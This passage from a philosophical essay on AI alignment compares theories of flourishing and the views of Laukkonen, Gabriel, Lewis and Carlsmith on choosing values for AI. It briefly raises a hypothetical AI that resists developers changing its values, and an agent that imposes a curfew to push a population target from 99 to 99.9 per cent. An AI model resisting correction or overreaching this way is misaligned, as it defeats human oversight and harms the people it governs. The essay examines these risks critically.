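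They want AI systems that remain safe and also actively support human and ecological flourishing. To say what flourishing is, they draw on four families of theories:

- Hedonic theories identify it with pleasure, satisfaction and freedom from suffering.
- Desire theories identify it with getting what one wants, or would want if better informed.
- Objective list theories hold that things such as friendship, knowledge and achievement are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them.
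- Perfectionist theories identify it with virtue and the excellent use of human capacities.

Laukkonen and colleagues decline to choose among these elements because they think the elements support one another. A person who develops patience and courage is better able to reach worthwhile goals, and reaching them may satisfy her and make her happy.

These theories easily explain what is wrong with the sedated world, where nobody achieves anything, has friends or exercises a virtue. In most versions of the story, they also distinguish the midwife's life from the copyist's. But suppose the copyist loves copying and enjoys her days exactly as much as the midwife does. Their lives are then equally good according to the hedonic and desire theories, while the midwife's is probably better according to the other two. An AI careers adviser would need to know which theory to follow before saying whether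 the copyist should retrain.

The researchers think the copyist should decide. They want users and communities to choose what kind of support they get. A user might ask for an assistant that only follows instructions, or for one that reminds her of her longer-term aims when she is about to put them off again. The researchers warn against systems that push people towards a narrow set of values or treat well-being as "a single objective to maximize", though they are less careful in their abstract, which lists "maximizing human flourishing" among the things that might help. They would also like many centres of oversight instead of a single authority.

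This protects people from having somebody else's idea of the good life forced on them. It is less clear how it helps the "ecological" part of flourishing, since a wood cannot be a user and all four families of theories are mainly about what is good for a person. If a town's residents ask an AI system to help them replace a wood with a car park, letting users choose will not protect the trees. The researchers also acknowledge basic unanswered questions about which values such systems should promote and how users can meaningfully consent. They list developers, companies that deploy the systems, institutions, users and communities as groups that might specify the values, and these groups will often disagree.

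### Principles that people can endorse

Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, looks for a fair way to settle such disagreements. He compares several things an AI system could follow. Instructions can be disastrous if taken literally, as when King Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. Preferences can be malicious, and people who have had very little may have learned not to want more. A person's objective interests, such as health, shelter, education and friendship, are a better guide. But theft may be in someone's interest, and a theory of interests doesn't settle whose interests count or how to trade them off.

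Gabriel therefore recommends that AI follow moral principles. He points out that in practice it would follow people's beliefs about value, not "value itself". Even if one moral theory were true and known, reasonable people would still disagree, and building it into powerful machines would impose it on everyone who did not accept it. He considers it more important to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse. The same argument counts against building a life-centred theory into AI, even if that theory is correct.

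He considers three ways of finding such principles. One is to look for values that people already agree on for different reasons, and he thinks human rights are the best candidate. A Muslim and an atheist may both believe that nobody should be tortured, though they would explain it differently. An AI system that respected human rights would not sedate humanity. But the rights with the widest support, those against interference, give little guidance about which good things to pursue, and rights that give more guidance, such as a right to health care, have less support.

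Another way to choose principles for AI is to ask which ones people would pick from behind the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own moral beliefs or their position in society and so can't favour themselves. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe, and might also want it to stay under human control and benefit the worst off. Their choice could differ for a personal assistant and for a system that runs hospitals, and nobody yet knows exactly which kinds of AI the principles will have to cover.

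The third way is to combine people's views by voting or some other rule. Suppose three villagers have to choose between a farm, a forest and a housing estate. Anna ranks them in that order. Ben prefers the forest, then the estate, then the farm, and Clara prefers the estate, then the farm, then the forest. Two of the three prefer the farm to the forest, two prefer the forest to the estate, and two prefer the estate to the farm, so each option loses to another by majority vote. Gabriel notes that theorists have proved that every rule for combining rankings breaks some condition that looks reasonable. Voting also can't settle who should have a vote, or how to count animals and people who are not yet born.

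Gabriel's approach therefore replaces the question of which lives are better with the question of how to decide together. This is probably an advantage for governing powerful machines. An agent that protected the rights of the midwife and the copyist could leave each of them to judge her own life. But people who take part in such a procedure still need some views about what is good, just as people who answer surveys about health weights do. A fair procedure makes acting on those views more legitimate, but it does not show that they are true.

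### Protecting conditions instead of maximising a score

Part of the trouble with the four worlds comes from always maximizing a score. Gabriel discusses *satisficing*, which means aiming for enough of something instead of as much as possible. He also mentions quantilizers, proposed agents that are indifferent among a top group of good outcomes. The algae planet is attractive only to an agent that wants as much biomass as possible, since an agent that wants enough biomass has no reason to cover the planet with it.

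If we require a score of at least 4 on every measure in the table, the algae and the machines fail, but the sedated world passes along with the first. To exclude the sedated world, we have to add a condition that people are awake and free to direct their lives. A condition represents what is wrong with sedation better than a weight on wakefulness does, because it prevents any number of extra person-years from making up for a lack of wakefulness.

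Protecting conditions also requires much less agreement. People who disagree about whether prayer, football or mathematics is the best use of an afternoon may all want clean water, schools and protection from violence. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly ask for methods that support the conditions in which people and communities thrive. An agent that only protected such conditions would have to make sure that the copyist could leave, but it would never need to rank the midwife's life against the copyist's.

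Somebody still has to choose the conditions and decide how much is enough. The conditions can also conflict, as when a dam would give a town clean water but dry out a marsh. Limiting the score does not necessarily limit the agent's effort. An agent told to make as certain as possible that the population stays above some level may impose a curfew to raise the probability from 99 per cent to 99.9. The designers would have to limit how hard it tries, or give it further conditions that it may not break while protecting the population level.

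### Deciding what successors will value

Choices like these may affect people and machines for a very long time. C. S. Lewis, the Christian writer and novelist, imagined an extreme version of the problem in *The Abolition of Man*, in which one generation has enough scientific control over human nature to decide what all later generations will value. He called the few who make the decision "the conditioners".

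People who want a natural basis for values might appeal to instinct, especially an instinct to preserve the species. Lewis doubted that we have such an instinct, but his main objection was that instincts conflict. A soldier guarding a bridge may have one impulse to run and another to stay with his friends. He can't use either impulse to decide between them, because both are in question. Calling one of them deeper doesn't help. If "deeper" means stronger or more widespread, that is a fact about the impulse, and he can still ask whether to obey it. If it means worthier, he is using a standard that did not come from instinct.

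This is the problem of derivation again, applied to motives instead of lives. In an essay on Lewis's book, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith briefly treats the argument as an instance of the gap between what is and what ought to be. He is more interested in the conditioners, because people who design advanced AI might end up in a similar position. Lewis believed that only an objective moral law, which he called the Tao, could make the conditioners' influence legitimate. Without it, he thought, they would shape later generations as a poultry-keeper manages his birds, for purposes the birds know nothing about.

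Lewis also thought that conditioners who regarded values as natural facts could not rely on their sense of duty. They would have to decide whether later generations should have such a sense, so it could not be both the judge and the thing being judged. Carlsmith replies that someone who sees herself as part of nature "can and must be both judge and thing-to-be-judged". Suppose we could make ourselves love suffering instead of joy. We could refuse because we do not want the world full of suffering that would result, and there is no confusion in relying on our current values to make that choice.

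The reply answers the charge of confusion, but it does not show that our values are the right ones to pass on. A mind that cared only about making paperclips could refuse to change for the same kind of reason. It also does not help anyone who hopes to rank instincts by instinct alone, because the person who refuses to love suffering relies on everything she cares about, including things she learned from her parents, her friends and books.

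Carlsmith also denies that shaping the values of successors has to be tyranny. If you can create either Alice, who will want only paperclips, or Bob, who will love joy and beauty and be glad to exist, you do Bob no wrong by creating him. Changing Alice's mind by force once she exists is morally different. Carlsmith admits that present methods of training AI may be closer to changing Alice than to creating Bob, because developers repeatedly adjust a system that already exists, and at some stage it might have values that it does not want them to change.

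Creating only people who are glad to exist would not be enough to prevent tyranny either. Carlsmith imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. Such a future could contain an enormous amount of healthy, active life, and nobody in it would complain. Carlsmith thinks our civilisation should become far wiser before it makes irrevocable choices about its long-term future, and that it should make them through a fair, inclusive and politically legitimate process.
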